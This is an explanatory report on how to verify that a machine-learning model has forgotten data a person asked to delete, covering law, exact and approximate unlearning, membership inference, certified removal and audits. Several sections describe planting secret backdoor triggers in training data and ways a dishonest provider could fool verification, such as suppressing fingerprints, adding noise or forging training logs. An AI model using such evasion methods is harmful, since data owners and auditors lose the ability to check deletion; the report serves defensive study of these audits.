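# Verifying that a machine-learning model has forgotten requested data

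## What it means for a model to forget, and what the 2022 survey left unsettled

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, ideally without retraining it from scratch. Engineers want it so they can remove data that an attacker has poisoned, correct a bias, or honour a person's request for deletion. Verification is the separate task of checking whether the unlearning worked. It is hardest for the people with the most at stake, such as the person who requested the deletion, because the model usually runs on the provider's servers and outsiders see only its outputs.

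### Why deleting the record is not enough

Suppose a company trains a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, on one million documents from the web. Forty of them are forum posts by a woman named Ana, who mentions in a few that she has epilepsy. Ana asks the company to delete her data. The company can easily delete the forty posts from its database, but removing their influence on the trained model is harder.

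A neural network consists of numerical parameters, often billions of them, which training sets through a long series of small corrections. At each step the training program draws a random batch of documents, measures how badly the network predicts them, and shifts the parameters to reduce the error. When a batch contains one of Ana's posts, the post contributes to the shift. The next step starts from the shifted parameters, so her post also slightly affects every later correction, including those from other people's documents. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) lists this dependence and the random order of the batches among the main obstacles to unlearning. No parameter holds Ana's posts, and subtracting the forty corrections they contributed to would not give the parameters that training without her posts would have reached, because the later corrections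 would have been different.

Forgetting is easier to verify in systems that keep data where an engineer can find it. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, stores some of its training items outright, and a chatbot that looks up answers in a connected database keeps those records in the database. Neural networks don't store their training data in a place where an engineer can look it up.

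### What the law asks for

In the European Union, Ana's request is based on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. She needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and the company may refuse for any of five reasons, such as freedom of expression or a legal duty to keep the data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, ran a joint inquiry into the right to erasure. For its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 authorities sent out a questionnaire and 764 organisations answered it. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about personal data in back-ups, and several found organisations that had only masked or pseudonymised data they should have deleted. For back-ups, the EDPB recommends that organisations verify erasure and "be able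 to demonstrate such erasure". The recommendation is not binding and does not concern trained models, but the EDPB is still asking for evidence of deletion in ordinary storage, where checking is far easier than in a neural network.

In its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026), the French data-protection authority, CNIL, applies the right to erasure to models that are not anonymous, meaning that someone could extract personal data from them. CNIL considers that large language models built from public sources generally fall in this class. It names retraining as the most effective remedy because it removes the data from the model itself. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL accepts filters on the system's outputs, while acknowledging that these leave the data in the model.

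What the law requires therefore depends partly on cost. In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model, and the provider may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals details of a person's insurance settlement, and the provider must in principle offer a solution. Ana would fall between the two, as a private person with sensitive health data in a model that is expensive to retrain. CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, providers will have to grant some requests they can refuse today. Verification matters legally because someone has to establish whether a cheaper technique works before a regulator can expect companies to use it.

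### The retrained reference

Ana's forty posts are the forget set, and the other 999,960 documents are the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is called a retrained reference, and researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the unlearned model with it.

The comparison needs some care because training is random. Two runs on the same documents, with the batches in a different order, end with different parameters. The definition of exact unlearning therefore compares probability distributions over models. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, a procedure *U* is exact if

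$$\Pr\big(A(D \setminus D_f) \in T\big) \;=\; \Pr\big(U(D, D_f, A(D)) \in T\big)$$

for every set *T* of possible models, every training set *D* and every forget set *D<sub>f</sub>* within it. Here *A* is the learning algorithm, so the left side describes retraining without the forget set, and the right side describes applying *U* to the model that the company already has. Let *T* be, for instance, all the models that rate "Ana has epilepsy" as more likely than not. Retraining produces a model in that set with some probability, and exact unlearning has to do so with the same probability. A weaker version of the definition compares only the models' outputs and ignores their parameters.

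Exactness is therefore a property of a procedure. Nobody can determine it from a single finished model, because training may reach the same parameters with or without Ana's posts, a possibility that Nguyen and colleagues raise.

Retraining from scratch is exact by construction. Other exact methods need less computation, and the best known is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). SISA divides the training set into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines the sub-models (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Reliable Forgetting*). With ten equal shards and all of Ana's posts in one of them, the company retrains on about a tenth of the data. If her posts are scattered across all ten, it saves little. The company also has to adopt SISA before training, so the method doesn't help with a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

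Approximate unlearning gives up the equality and aims only to come close to the retrained reference, in parameters or in behaviour. One common method reverses training on the forget set, changing the parameters to increase the error on Ana's posts. Another trains the model briefly on the forget set with false labels. Certified removal, a stricter branch, comes with a proven bound on the remaining difference. For other approximate methods, measuring the difference directly requires producing the retrained reference, and a company that can do that has little need of the approximation. Even with the reference, it is hard to say how large a distance in parameters should count as failure, because two correct retraining runs also differ from each other.

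### Influence, output and procedure

Someone who asks whether the model has forgotten Ana may be asking whether her posts still influence it, whether it can still produce the information in them, or whether the company carried out the deletion procedure it promised, and these questions can have different answers.

Suppose the million documents also include a newspaper interview in which Ana talks about her epilepsy. The company retrains from scratch without her forty posts. By definition, this removes the posts' influence, but the new model may still output that Ana has epilepsy because the interview stayed in the retain set. Xue and colleagues argue that current verification overlooks such cases and that the resulting claim of forgetting is misleading. Under the definition, adding the interview to the forget set would solve the problem, but Ana cannot know which documents the company holds,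 and the newspaper may have its own right to keep the interview public.

A correct answer about Ana also doesn't prove that the model retains her posts. CNIL points out that a language model can generate a statement from patterns in other data or get it from an attached search function or database.

The absence of Ana's information from a model's answers is equally weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. If the company leaves the model unchanged but installs a filter that blocks every answer containing her name, users learn nothing about her from ordinary queries, while her posts influence the parameters exactly as before. Anyone who obtains the model without the filter, or finds a phrasing that the filter misses, may recover the information. CNIL warns that this kind of blacklist may even add to the harm by altering the statistics of the outputs enough to help an attacker work out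 who has objected.

Approximate methods can overshoot in a similar way. A retrained reference model would still predict much of an ordinary forum post correctly, because forum posts resemble one another. A model that fails only on Ana's posts therefore differs from the reference, and the failure makes her posts stand out. On one metric that Nguyen and colleagues review, an extreme score may mean that the model changed so severely that an observer could detect the unlearning.

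Procedure concerns the company's conduct. A company can faithfully run a weak approximate method and still leave much of the data's influence in the model. It can also do nothing and pass every test of outputs, because forty posts in a million may never have left a trace that anyone could extract. Evidence about conduct comes more from training logs, code and hardware than from the model's answers. If an auditor can establish that the company retrained on the retain set alone and now uses the resulting model, that also settles the question of influence. The model may still be able to produce the fact, as the newspaper interview shows.

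### The survey of September 2022

Nguyen and colleagues list verifiability as a design requirement for unlearning systems, along with others such as speed and accuracy (section 2.3). They call verification a "mandatory demand from users" and ask developers to give end users a way to check. In their workflow, the model is checked after unlearning and before release, and if it fails, it is retrained on the retain set.

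Section 2.4 of the survey says that verification should certify that nobody can easily tell unlearned models from retrained ones. In the feature injection test, the tester adds an artificial feature that is zero for every item in the retain set and perfectly correlated with the labels in the forget set. Training should give this feature a substantial weight, and successful unlearning should bring the weight back to zero. The test works only for linear and logistic models, which have one visible weight per feature. The interclass confusion test swaps labels between some items of two classes, trains a model on the result, unlearns the mislabelled items, and measures how much the model still confuses the two classes. The survey also lists membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data, and backdoor tests, which check whether the model still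 reacts to a secret trigger that a user planted. It includes measures of how much information leaks when an attacker compares the model before and after unlearning, and a scheme for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. The slow-down attack fits poorly in this list because it poisons data to make unlearning require more computation, which doesn't show whether the deletion succeeded.

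Most of these tests examine a model's behaviour, although the goal is for it to resemble a retrained model. Feature injection, interclass confusion and backdoors also require someone to alter the data before training, which is no longer possible for Ana's posts because the company has already used them. Nguyen and colleagues also think backdoors may be too intrusive for a trustworthy system and prone to false positives.

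The 2022 survey discusses the state of verification most directly in section 8.1, "Summary and Trends". It states that verification is needed and should be independent, and that only a few works address it. It calls the definition of success "still controversial" because different unlearning methods use different metrics, and the threshold between pass and fail depends on the application. So if a membership test guessed correctly about Ana's posts 55 times in 100, where a coin would manage 50, there would be no agreed rule for deciding whether the company had complied.

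The 2022 survey's list of open research questions, in section 8.2, includes design requirements, benchmarks, adversarial attacks, data streams and causality, but has no entry for verification. The list mentions verification only under interpretable machine unlearning, as something that explanations of a model might one day make possible. So the survey recorded the lack of a standard without setting out what one would have to contain.

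### The verification survey of 2025

Xue and colleagues, in a survey devoted to this gap, distinguish the data owner, who asks for deletion; the model provider, who carries it out; and the auditor, who checks it. They define verification as a yes-or-no function of the unlearned model and the forget set that returns "yes" when no remaining influence is detectable. But what is detectable depends on the test, so this definition does not resolve the problem of thresholds.

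They divide the methods by the evidence each one uses. Behavioural methods examine the model's responses to chosen inputs, using planted or natural fingerprints, privacy attacks such as membership inference, and performance measures such as the time the model needs to relearn what it lost. Parametric methods examine the parameters or the record of training, either through a mathematical bound, as in certified removal, or by replaying training logs to confirm that no forgotten item was used. This division differs from the one between influence and procedure, because the parametric group includes both certificates, which limit influence, and replayed logs, which document a procedure.

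Xue and colleagues score the methods on seven criteria. They credit no behavioural method with theoretical guarantees or accuracy, and no parametric method with efficiency or the ability to work without access to the model's internals. A dishonest provider can fool both kinds of method. It can train a model to suppress a fingerprint, or add noise that weakens a privacy attack, without removing the data's influence. Xue and colleagues trace this weakness to the "decoupling between observable behavior and true memory state". The provider can also forge training logs, because different data can lead to nearly the same parameters.

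The survey ends with seven open questions, the first of which is still how to define forgetting. Xue and colleagues cite work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model passes one verification criterion but fails another, and warn that a provider could publish only the favourable result. Providers could thus exploit the dispute over metrics that Nguyen and colleagues noted in 2022. Other questions concern the reliability of existing methods, their robustness outside the laboratory, duplicate data, and ways of combining less demanding behavioural checks with stricter parametric ones. Membership tests work best on unusual items and tend to underestimate failures on ordinary ones, so a test might detect that a model retains Ana's post about a rare seizure but miss that it also retains her thirty-nine posts about her garden.

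The remaining question is how to verify forgetting in large language models, where full retraining is so expensive that an auditor usually has no retrained model to serve as ground truth for calibrating a behavioural test. As a partial substitute, Xue and colleagues propose retraining small components of the model, or retraining on small subsets of the data, and checking several independent signals against one another.

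## Tests run from outside the company

A user who can only query a company's model has no retrained model to compare it with. Before training, however, the user can add something to their data that will leave a recognisable trace in the model, then look for that trace after the deletion. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, turned this idea into a statistical test known as backdoor-based verification.

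### The secret trigger

The test applies to classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Each participating user independently picks a random target label and a secret random trigger, such as four pixel positions to set to white. The user applies the trigger to some of their images, changes the labels of those images to the target, and uploads all their images. If the company trains on these images, the model learns to return the target label when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.

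Soon after training, the user sends the model some new images with the trigger and records how often it returns the target label. They also need the rate for a model that never trained on their trigger, which they can find by testing the trigger before uploading any data or by testing a different random trigger later. Then they request deletion and send another batch of marked images. The user should send all these images anonymously, because a company that recognised the queries could answer from a special model trained without their data.

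The trigger sometimes fails in a model trained on it and sometimes succeeds by chance in one that was not, so the user has to choose a threshold. The hypothesis under test is that the company deleted the data. The user can err by accusing a company that complied or by clearing one that did not.

As an illustration, suppose the trigger succeeds 10% of the time if the company deleted the data and 80% of the time if it kept them. The user sends 30 queries and accuses the company if 14 or more succeed. If the queries succeed or fail independently, the two error rates are

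$$\Pr(\text{false accusation}) = \sum_{k=14}^{30} \binom{30}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{30-k} \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

$$\Pr(\text{missed violation}) = \sum_{k=0}^{13} \binom{30}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{30-k} \approx 1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 3 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. Lowering the threshold to 10 successes would cut missed violations to about 4 in a billion, but false accusations would rise to about 1 in 2,200. With more queries the user can reduce both.

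Sommer and colleagues tried the test on five datasets (two of handwritten characters, two of photographs and one of news articles) and four neural network architectures. When 5% of users took part, marked half of their data and made 30 queries each, both error rates were below 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger succeeded 95.7% of the time for users whose data were in the training set and 7.8% of the time for the others. A standard defence against backdoors weakened the triggers but did not defeat the test. On the worst-affected of the four image datasets, the trigger's success rate fell from 95.6% to 66.6%, leaving a missed-violation rate of about 5 in 100,000.

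These error rates are based on the average success rate across users, and some individuals did worse. A few users would have accused an honest company, because their trigger worked on a model that had never trained on their data. Someone else had probably chosen a similar trigger and the same target label. Depending on the dataset, between 0.04% and 8.1% of single-user tests did not meet the 0.001 standard for missed violations. When three users pooled their results, the figure was 0.04% or less.

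For most of the datasets, Sommer and colleagues simulated deletion by leaving some users out of the training set from the start. The experiments therefore show that the test can distinguish a model trained on marked data from a model never trained on that data, which is what exact unlearning should produce. They do not show how the test performs after approximate unlearning.

### Limits and attempted repairs

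The user must mark the data before training and own at least a few tens of items. Ana's forty posts might have been enough, but a language model learns from running text, which has no labels that she could have changed. A pass applies only to the model that the user queried, so the test cannot detect any older copy that the company might keep for internal use.

The colliding triggers are an example of the false positives Nguyen and colleagues warned about. They also objected that backdoors are intrusive, and Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) add in *SMI* that people may regard such audits as tampering with the model's task. According to *Learn to Unlearn* (2023), another survey, there is a high risk that users would plant backdoors to attack the model. A company that agreed to accept secretly marked data would have trouble distinguishing audits from attacks.

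Another weakness is that the user checks the same items they asked the company to delete, so the company can infer from the request which of the model's answers will be checked. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses influential sample pairs to separate the deleted items from the one being checked. The user chooses one image, the reaction sample, and slightly alters a group of other images, the trigger samples, so that training on them shifts the model's parameters and makes it misclassify the reaction sample. The user later requests deletion of the trigger samples and checks the reaction sample, which the model should then classify correctly. This makes the test harder to anticipate, but the user still has to alter data in advance, and the model has to misclassify the reaction sample for as long as the trigger samples remain.

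Marked items are also a poor guide to unmarked ones. If Ana had marked twenty posts and left twenty alone, a trigger that stopped working would be direct evidence only about the marked twenty. This hardly matters after full retraining, because the company removes all forty together. For approximate unlearning, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *SMS* that accuracy falls much faster on marked items than on genuine ones, so the trigger can stop working while the model still retains the genuine data.

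Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, model seeding, which puts a user-specific mark, or seed, into the genuine items and leaves the labels unchanged. While training the model on its ordinary task, the company also trains it on a second task that makes it encode each whole item, including the seed. The user then trains a separate verifier to recognise the seed's effect in the model's outputs. They report that this works for both exact and approximate unlearning on three datasets. However, the method depends on the company training honestly, agreeing to run the second task, and cheating only when asked to delete data. A larger seed is easier to detect in the model, but the company is also more likely to notice it.

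### Membership inference

Ana's posts contain no trigger or seed, but an outsider could still try membership inference, which needs neither. Training reduces a model's error on the items it uses, so the model tends to predict those items a little better than similar ones it has never processed. Simple tests compare the error with a threshold. Stronger tests use many reference models, some trained with the item and some without, and check which group the target model resembles more. Researchers also use these tests to check the bound, epsilon, claimed in certified removal.

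If a well-calibrated test identifies Ana's posts as training data after the company says it has unlearned them, that is evidence that the posts still influence the model. If the test doesn't identify them, the model may have forgotten them, or the test may have been too weak to detect their influence. Many evaluations of unlearning nevertheless treat a failure to identify the data as a success for the unlearning method.

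Sun and colleagues criticise the use of membership tests to audit unlearning. A membership test is trained to separate training items from items the model has never used, but an auditor applies it to unlearned items, which may resemble neither. Approximate unlearning often pushes the model away from the forget set, which can leave it with unusual internal representations of those items. Sun and colleagues derive an upper bound on the test's error that includes an extra term, which grows with the mismatch between the items used to build the test and the items under audit. The auditor cannot measure this mismatch. A larger upper bound does not prove that the actual error is larger, but it does mean that good performance on ordinary members and non-members does not guarantee good performance on unlearned items.

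One proposed method estimates what share of the forget set now looks like data the model never used. It treats the internal features of the forget set as a mixture of the features of known training items and known outside items, and finds the proportion that best fits. It needs no reference models, gives a range of uncertainty by resampling, and outperformed the membership tests in the paper's experiments. But the mixture assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's own critique, because if unlearned items can be unlike both groups, no mixture of the two will describe them well. The auditor also needs access to the model's features and a sample of its training data, which an outsider like Ana does not have.

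Stronger tests have found data that weaker ones missed. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, a more rigorous membership test detected texts with very high confidence after language models had supposedly unlearned them. *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting* reports that many methods for removing a whole class from a classifier pass the standard tests but still leave traces of the class.

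Most membership tests work poorly on the ordinary training data of large language models. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training item above a random outside item. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. To find out how well a strong test could do, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). With 128 reference models per attack and one pass over the data, as is common in practice, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70. When a small model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Ana's posts would therefore be harder to detect if they appeared only once in the company's documents than if other sites had copied them.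 Few outside auditors could afford to train even one reference model as large as a commercial system.

Tests that need less computation do worse, and some of their earlier successes came from flaws in how they were evaluated. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that used older Wikipedia articles as training items and newer ones as outside items. A classifier that saw only the text, and had no access to the language model, identified 94.7% of the training items while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones. To avoid this problem, the paper uses models saved partway through training and compares texts they had already trained on with texts from the same shuffled collection that came later. On models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six common tests did significantly better than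 chance. Differences in age or style also make a positive result less reliable, since a test that responds to those features of Ana's posts could "detect" them in a model that never trained on them.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) applied 18 tests to a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found a best AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical text was far easier to detect than other kinds, which may partly explain why this result is better than chance. Changing the kind of text shifted the AUC of some tests by as much as 0.42, so an auditor could not safely calibrate a test on news articles and use it on forum posts.

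Most of these tests also need the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), which commercial providers often withhold. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates such probabilities from generated text alone. On three commercial models released in 2025, its test identified on average 42% of training items at a false-positive rate of 5%. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's post is in the model, a positive result would raise that probability to about 89%, while a negative one would lower it only to about 38%. This calculation assumes that the error rates are right, which outsiders cannot easily confirm because the companies do not publish their training data.

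### Comparing the model's internal representations

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) and *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) show that a dishonest provider that has not unlearned the data can still pass tests that check only the model's outputs.

Zhou and colleagues respond with a verifier that examines a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an input on the way to its answer. The verifier receives the original model, the model that the provider submits as unlearned, and the forget set. It also receives a sample of retained data of the same size, matched by class when the request concerns individual items. It runs every item through both models and measures four kinds of change:

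- which of the network's units respond most strongly to the item;
- how far its representation has moved;
- whether the items closest to it are still the same ones;
- whether it still lies close to other items of its class, compared with what is normal in that model.

Any further training changes representations somewhat, so the verifier subtracts the average change in the retained sample from the average change in the forget set. It then shuffles the items between the two groups many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. It accepts the provider's claim only if at least two of the four differences, taken together, exceed what shuffling produces. Without the retained sample, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for requests to remove a whole class, and from 95.7% to 77.4% for requests to remove individual items.

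In the main experiments, on three image datasets, the verifier averaged 98.9% accuracy for class requests and 94.9% for sample requests. The best competing method, *TAPE* (2025), compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning and scored five to six percentage points lower. The verifier also rejected more than 99% of submissions designed to deceive output tests and at least 92.9% of updates that changed the model without unlearning the requested data, such as additional training on the forget set.

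These accuracy figures treat a completed run of an unlearning method as one the verifier should accept. But four of the six methods were approximate, and a completed run can still leave some of the data's influence in the model. The score therefore measures whether the provider carried out a targeted procedure more than whether the result matches a retrained reference. Partial compliance was also hard to detect. When Zhou and colleagues removed only three quarters of the requested data before retraining, the verifier still accepted 84% of class requests and 65% of sample requests.

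The method needs the original model, which the provider must have kept, and a runtime that faithfully shows the submitted model's representations. Zhou and colleagues assume such a runtime and leave open how to establish that the submitted model is the one the public uses. They tested only image classifiers. Their main sample requests covered 10% of the training data, whereas Ana's posts make up 0.004% of the company's documents.

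### The privacy cost of an audit

An auditor who receives retained data sees other people's records directly. An auditor who only queries the model can also learn about those records, according to *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026).

One proof concerns a provider who may carry out only a fraction η of the unlearning update, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about who else is in the training data. The auditor knows the forget set, can obtain similar data, and receives the model's output probabilities with random noise added. The proof covers convex models, such as regularised logistic regression, in which training has a single best solution. It also assumes that the auditor's choice of queries doesn't depend on the retained record they are curious about.

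In such a model, removing the forget set shifts the parameters in a certain direction, and the presence or absence of one retained record shifts them in another. A query can reveal whether the provider made the first shift only if the model's answer is sensitive to that direction. Unless the two directions are perpendicular, the same answer also carries some information about the retained record. Write α for the probability that the audit passes an incomplete deletion, α′ for the probability that it fails a complete one, and β for the auditor's advantage over guessing whether the record is in the training data. Then, apart from error terms,

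$$\beta \;\ge\; \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1 - \alpha - \alpha'), \qquad \kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

Here ρ measures how closely the two directions align, from −1 to 1, while ‖*g*‖ and ‖*G*‖ are the sizes of the record's effect and the forget set's effect. An accurate audit has small α and α′, which raises β for any record with a sizeable κ. Because of the factor 1/(1−η), catching a provider who did nearly all of the work loses more privacy than catching one who did nothing, since the auditor needs more sensitive evidence.

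Tang and colleagues simulated this with a small artificial dataset. When the forget set was at most a tenth of the training data, κ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed record. If the audit's two error rates were 5% each, β would be at least 0.18, so an auditor starting from even odds could guess that record's membership correctly 59% of the time. Most records had a κ close to zero. The exposed records affect the model much as the forget set does, so in Ana's case they might belong to other people who wrote about epilepsy on the same forum.

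The error terms vanish only as the training set grows while the number of queries and the noise stay fixed. Under those conditions, a small forget set also becomes harder to audit, so the simulation estimates the size of the leak better than the formula does. There is no proof for neural networks, but Tang and colleagues ran experiments with two kinds of network and two approximate unlearning methods. They found that additional queries made the audit more accurate but also increased the membership leak. Ten random queries were enough to detect a provider that had done only a tenth of the unlearning work.

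Adding noise to the answers reduces the leak but also weakens the audit, so the trade-off remains, and an auditor can compensate for the noise with more queries. The auditor could in principle choose queries that reveal nothing about the retained records, but would need to know those records already to design them. Tang and colleagues suggest combining privacy protection during training and unlearning with cryptographic proof that the provider ran the procedure, but they consider it an open problem to design an audit that is reliable, private and resistant to forgery.

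## Mathematical certificates and proofs of deletion

A behavioural test may find nothing only because it was too weak. A certificate avoids this problem by proving a limit on what an unlearning procedure can leave behind, whatever test an observer later tries. The standard form is certified removal. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defined it by loosening the equality that exact unlearning requires.

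### What epsilon promises

Let *x* be the item to remove. In the notation of the earlier definition, a procedure *U* achieves certified removal with bound ε if

$$e^{-\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr\big(U(D, x, A(D)) \in T\big)}{\Pr\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big)} \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}$$

for every set *T* of possible models, every training set *D* and every item *x* in it. The numerator describes unlearning and the denominator describes retraining. If epsilon is zero, the two probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact. The bound has two sides because a model can give the deletion away by remembering too much or by overshooting.

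Suppose an observer can inspect all the parameters of the company's model, and initially thinks it equally likely that the company trained on one of Ana's posts and then removed it, or that it never used the post. After inspecting the model, the observer can be at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) confident that the post was once there. This limit is about 52.5% for an epsilon of 0.1 and 73% for an epsilon of 1. For an epsilon of 5 it is 99.3%, which offers very little protection. Similarly, a membership test that wrongly flags 5% of never-used posts can correctly flag at most 5.5% of removed posts when epsilon is 0.1, and 13.6% when it is 1.

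These figures assume that a second parameter, δ, is zero. The relaxed definition requires only that each probability be at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the other plus δ. Roughly, δ is the chance that the ε bound fails. Guo and colleagues set it to 1 in 10,000 in their experiments.

### A corrective step and some noise

Guo and colleagues built a removal procedure for linear models such as logistic regression. When a deletion request arrives, the company does not retrain. It takes one corrective step, known as a Newton step, from the trained parameters *w*\*:

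$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here Δ measures how strongly the removed item influenced the parameters, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss (the error that training minimises) on the remaining data. In least-squares regression, the loss is quadratic, so the step gives the same parameters as retraining and epsilon is zero. In logistic regression, the resulting parameters differ slightly from the retrained ones.

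Even a tiny difference between the unlearned model and one retrained without the deleted item can reveal that item. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training item has a feature that no other item shares. Training gives that feature a non-zero weight only if the item was in the data. If unlearning shrinks the weight from 2 to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the item was in the training data. The company therefore adds a random term to the loss during the original training, which shifts the parameters by a random amount large enough to hide the difference.

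The proof requires a convex loss with a single lowest point, so that the step has one correct destination and the curvature limits its error. A neural network's loss has many low points. Without Ana's posts, training might have ended at a different one, which a single step from the old parameters would not reach.

Removing data from a linear model can be much faster than retraining it. In classifying a million photographs of scenes, with an epsilon of 1, a removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. Preparing the model for more than 10,000 removals lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. However, only the final linear layer was trained on those photographs. Its inputs were features from a neural network trained on other, public images, and the certificate did not cover that network's training data.

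Ana wants forty posts removed, and the definition above covers one. Nguyen and colleagues noted in 2022 that it was still an open question whether such bounds extend to larger groups. Guo and colleagues do have a bound for removing *m* of *n* items in one step:

$$\text{remaining error} \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma C^2 m^2}{\lambda^2 (n-m)}$$

where λ is the strength of regularisation, and *C* and γ are constants that limit each item's pull and how quickly the curvature changes. Because of the *m*², removing forty items together allows about 1,600 times the error of removing one. Removing them one at a time allows about 40 times. Bounds computed from the actual data were several orders of magnitude lower in the experiments and grew roughly in proportion to the number of items. The company keeps a running total and retrains when the total exceeds what the noise can hide.

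*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) uses a definition of removal that must hold for every group of up to *m* items. In exchange, the guarantee may fail for some unusual training sets, whose total probability is at most a chosen φ.

### Neural networks and the audit of epsilon

Two methods published in 2025 offer certificates for neural networks. Noisy fine-tuning, by Koloskova and colleagues, confines the parameters to a ball of fixed radius and adds random noise over a set number of training steps. The ball limits how far apart two starting models can be, and the noise gradually hides which of them the procedure started from. Ordinary training on the retain set then recovers some of the lost accuracy. Rewind-to-delete, by Mu and Klabjan, returns to an earlier saved version of the model, continues training on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Its proof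 covers only training in which every step uses the entire dataset, whereas language models train on small batches.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tested both methods alongside heuristic ones that have no valid guarantee for neural networks. Koloskova and Koyejo had helped develop noisy fine-tuning.

The audit repeats the whole process of training and unlearning. The researchers divide a pool of candidate data into batches, choose half at random, train a model on those and the retain set, and then make the model unlearn the chosen batches. An auditor examines the model's answers and guesses which batches were unlearned and which were never used. The auditor knows the initial parameters and the order of the data, and has learned from earlier runs how confident the model tends to be on each kind of batch.

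After perfect unlearning, the auditor can only guess. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six batches, so a guess is entirely right in 5% of runs. By the paper's formula, if epsilon is 1, the auditor can be entirely right in at most 28% of runs. If the auditor does much better than that over many runs, epsilon must be greater than 1. The audit reports the highest epsilon that the results rule out with 95% confidence, which is a lower bound on the true value.

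Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and a small text model trained on Shakespeare. For the text, they treated each role as a person and tried to make the model forget 33 of 300 roles. The table gives lower bounds on epsilon for several of the methods, with the CIFAR-100 forget set chosen at random.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
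|---|---:|---:|
| Noisy fine-tuning (certified) | about 0 | not tested |
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Reversed training on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.17 |

Rewind-to-delete also had small bounds. The heuristic methods' bounds often exceeded 50 or 60 on the photographs, and at that level an observer could be almost certain which data the company had removed. The Newton-style method has a proof for convex losses, much like that of Guo and colleagues, but the proof does not apply to this network. A company that advertised the certificate without checking its assumptions would be making a false promise.

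A low bound does not prove a claim, although a high one can refute it. Reversed training has no guarantee, yet its bound on Shakespeare was only 0.17. The bound for noisy fine-tuning stayed near zero even when the researchers set the target epsilon to 100,000, at which the certificate guarantees practically nothing. The method may forget far more than its proof establishes, or the audit may be too weak to find what remains. On a convex problem with a single parameter, where theory and measurement should agree more closely, the audit found a lower bound of about 2.5 for a certified epsilon of 10.

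The contrast in the table also partly reflects the design of the tests. For the certified methods, the auditor judged six batches of 750 images, since smaller batches gave too little signal. With 100 runs, even a perfect auditor could have reached a bound of only about 3.2. For the heuristic methods, the auditor judged 4,500 images individually, which allows much higher bounds. A result near zero still means the auditor barely beat chance, but the gap between 0 and 142.5 does not measure the relative amounts of information leaked.

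The main analysis covers only a delta of zero, but both certified methods allow a small positive delta, so a bound above their stated epsilon would not strictly refute their claims. The audit also requires dozens of complete training runs, so it is a way to evaluate an unlearning method in a laboratory. Ana cannot use it to check whether the company applied that method to her posts.

Another statistical audit raised similar doubts about fine-tuning. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, reports that even models that Google researchers had safely retrained failed a standard comparison with a retrained model, because changing the batch size was enough to alter their outputs. The researchers instead tested whether an unlearned model was closer to the retrained model or to the original. Fine-tuning and two other approximate methods failed, and only training on random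 labels passed. The researchers used simplified versions of the methods, so the results are not a ranking. The new test is also lenient, because a model can be closer to the retrained one than to the original and still retain much of the data's influence.

### Why parameters and training logs cannot prove deletion

A certificate applies to a procedure, so Ana also needs evidence that the company followed that procedure. The company could offer her the trained model's parameters or a training log. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that neither is enough.

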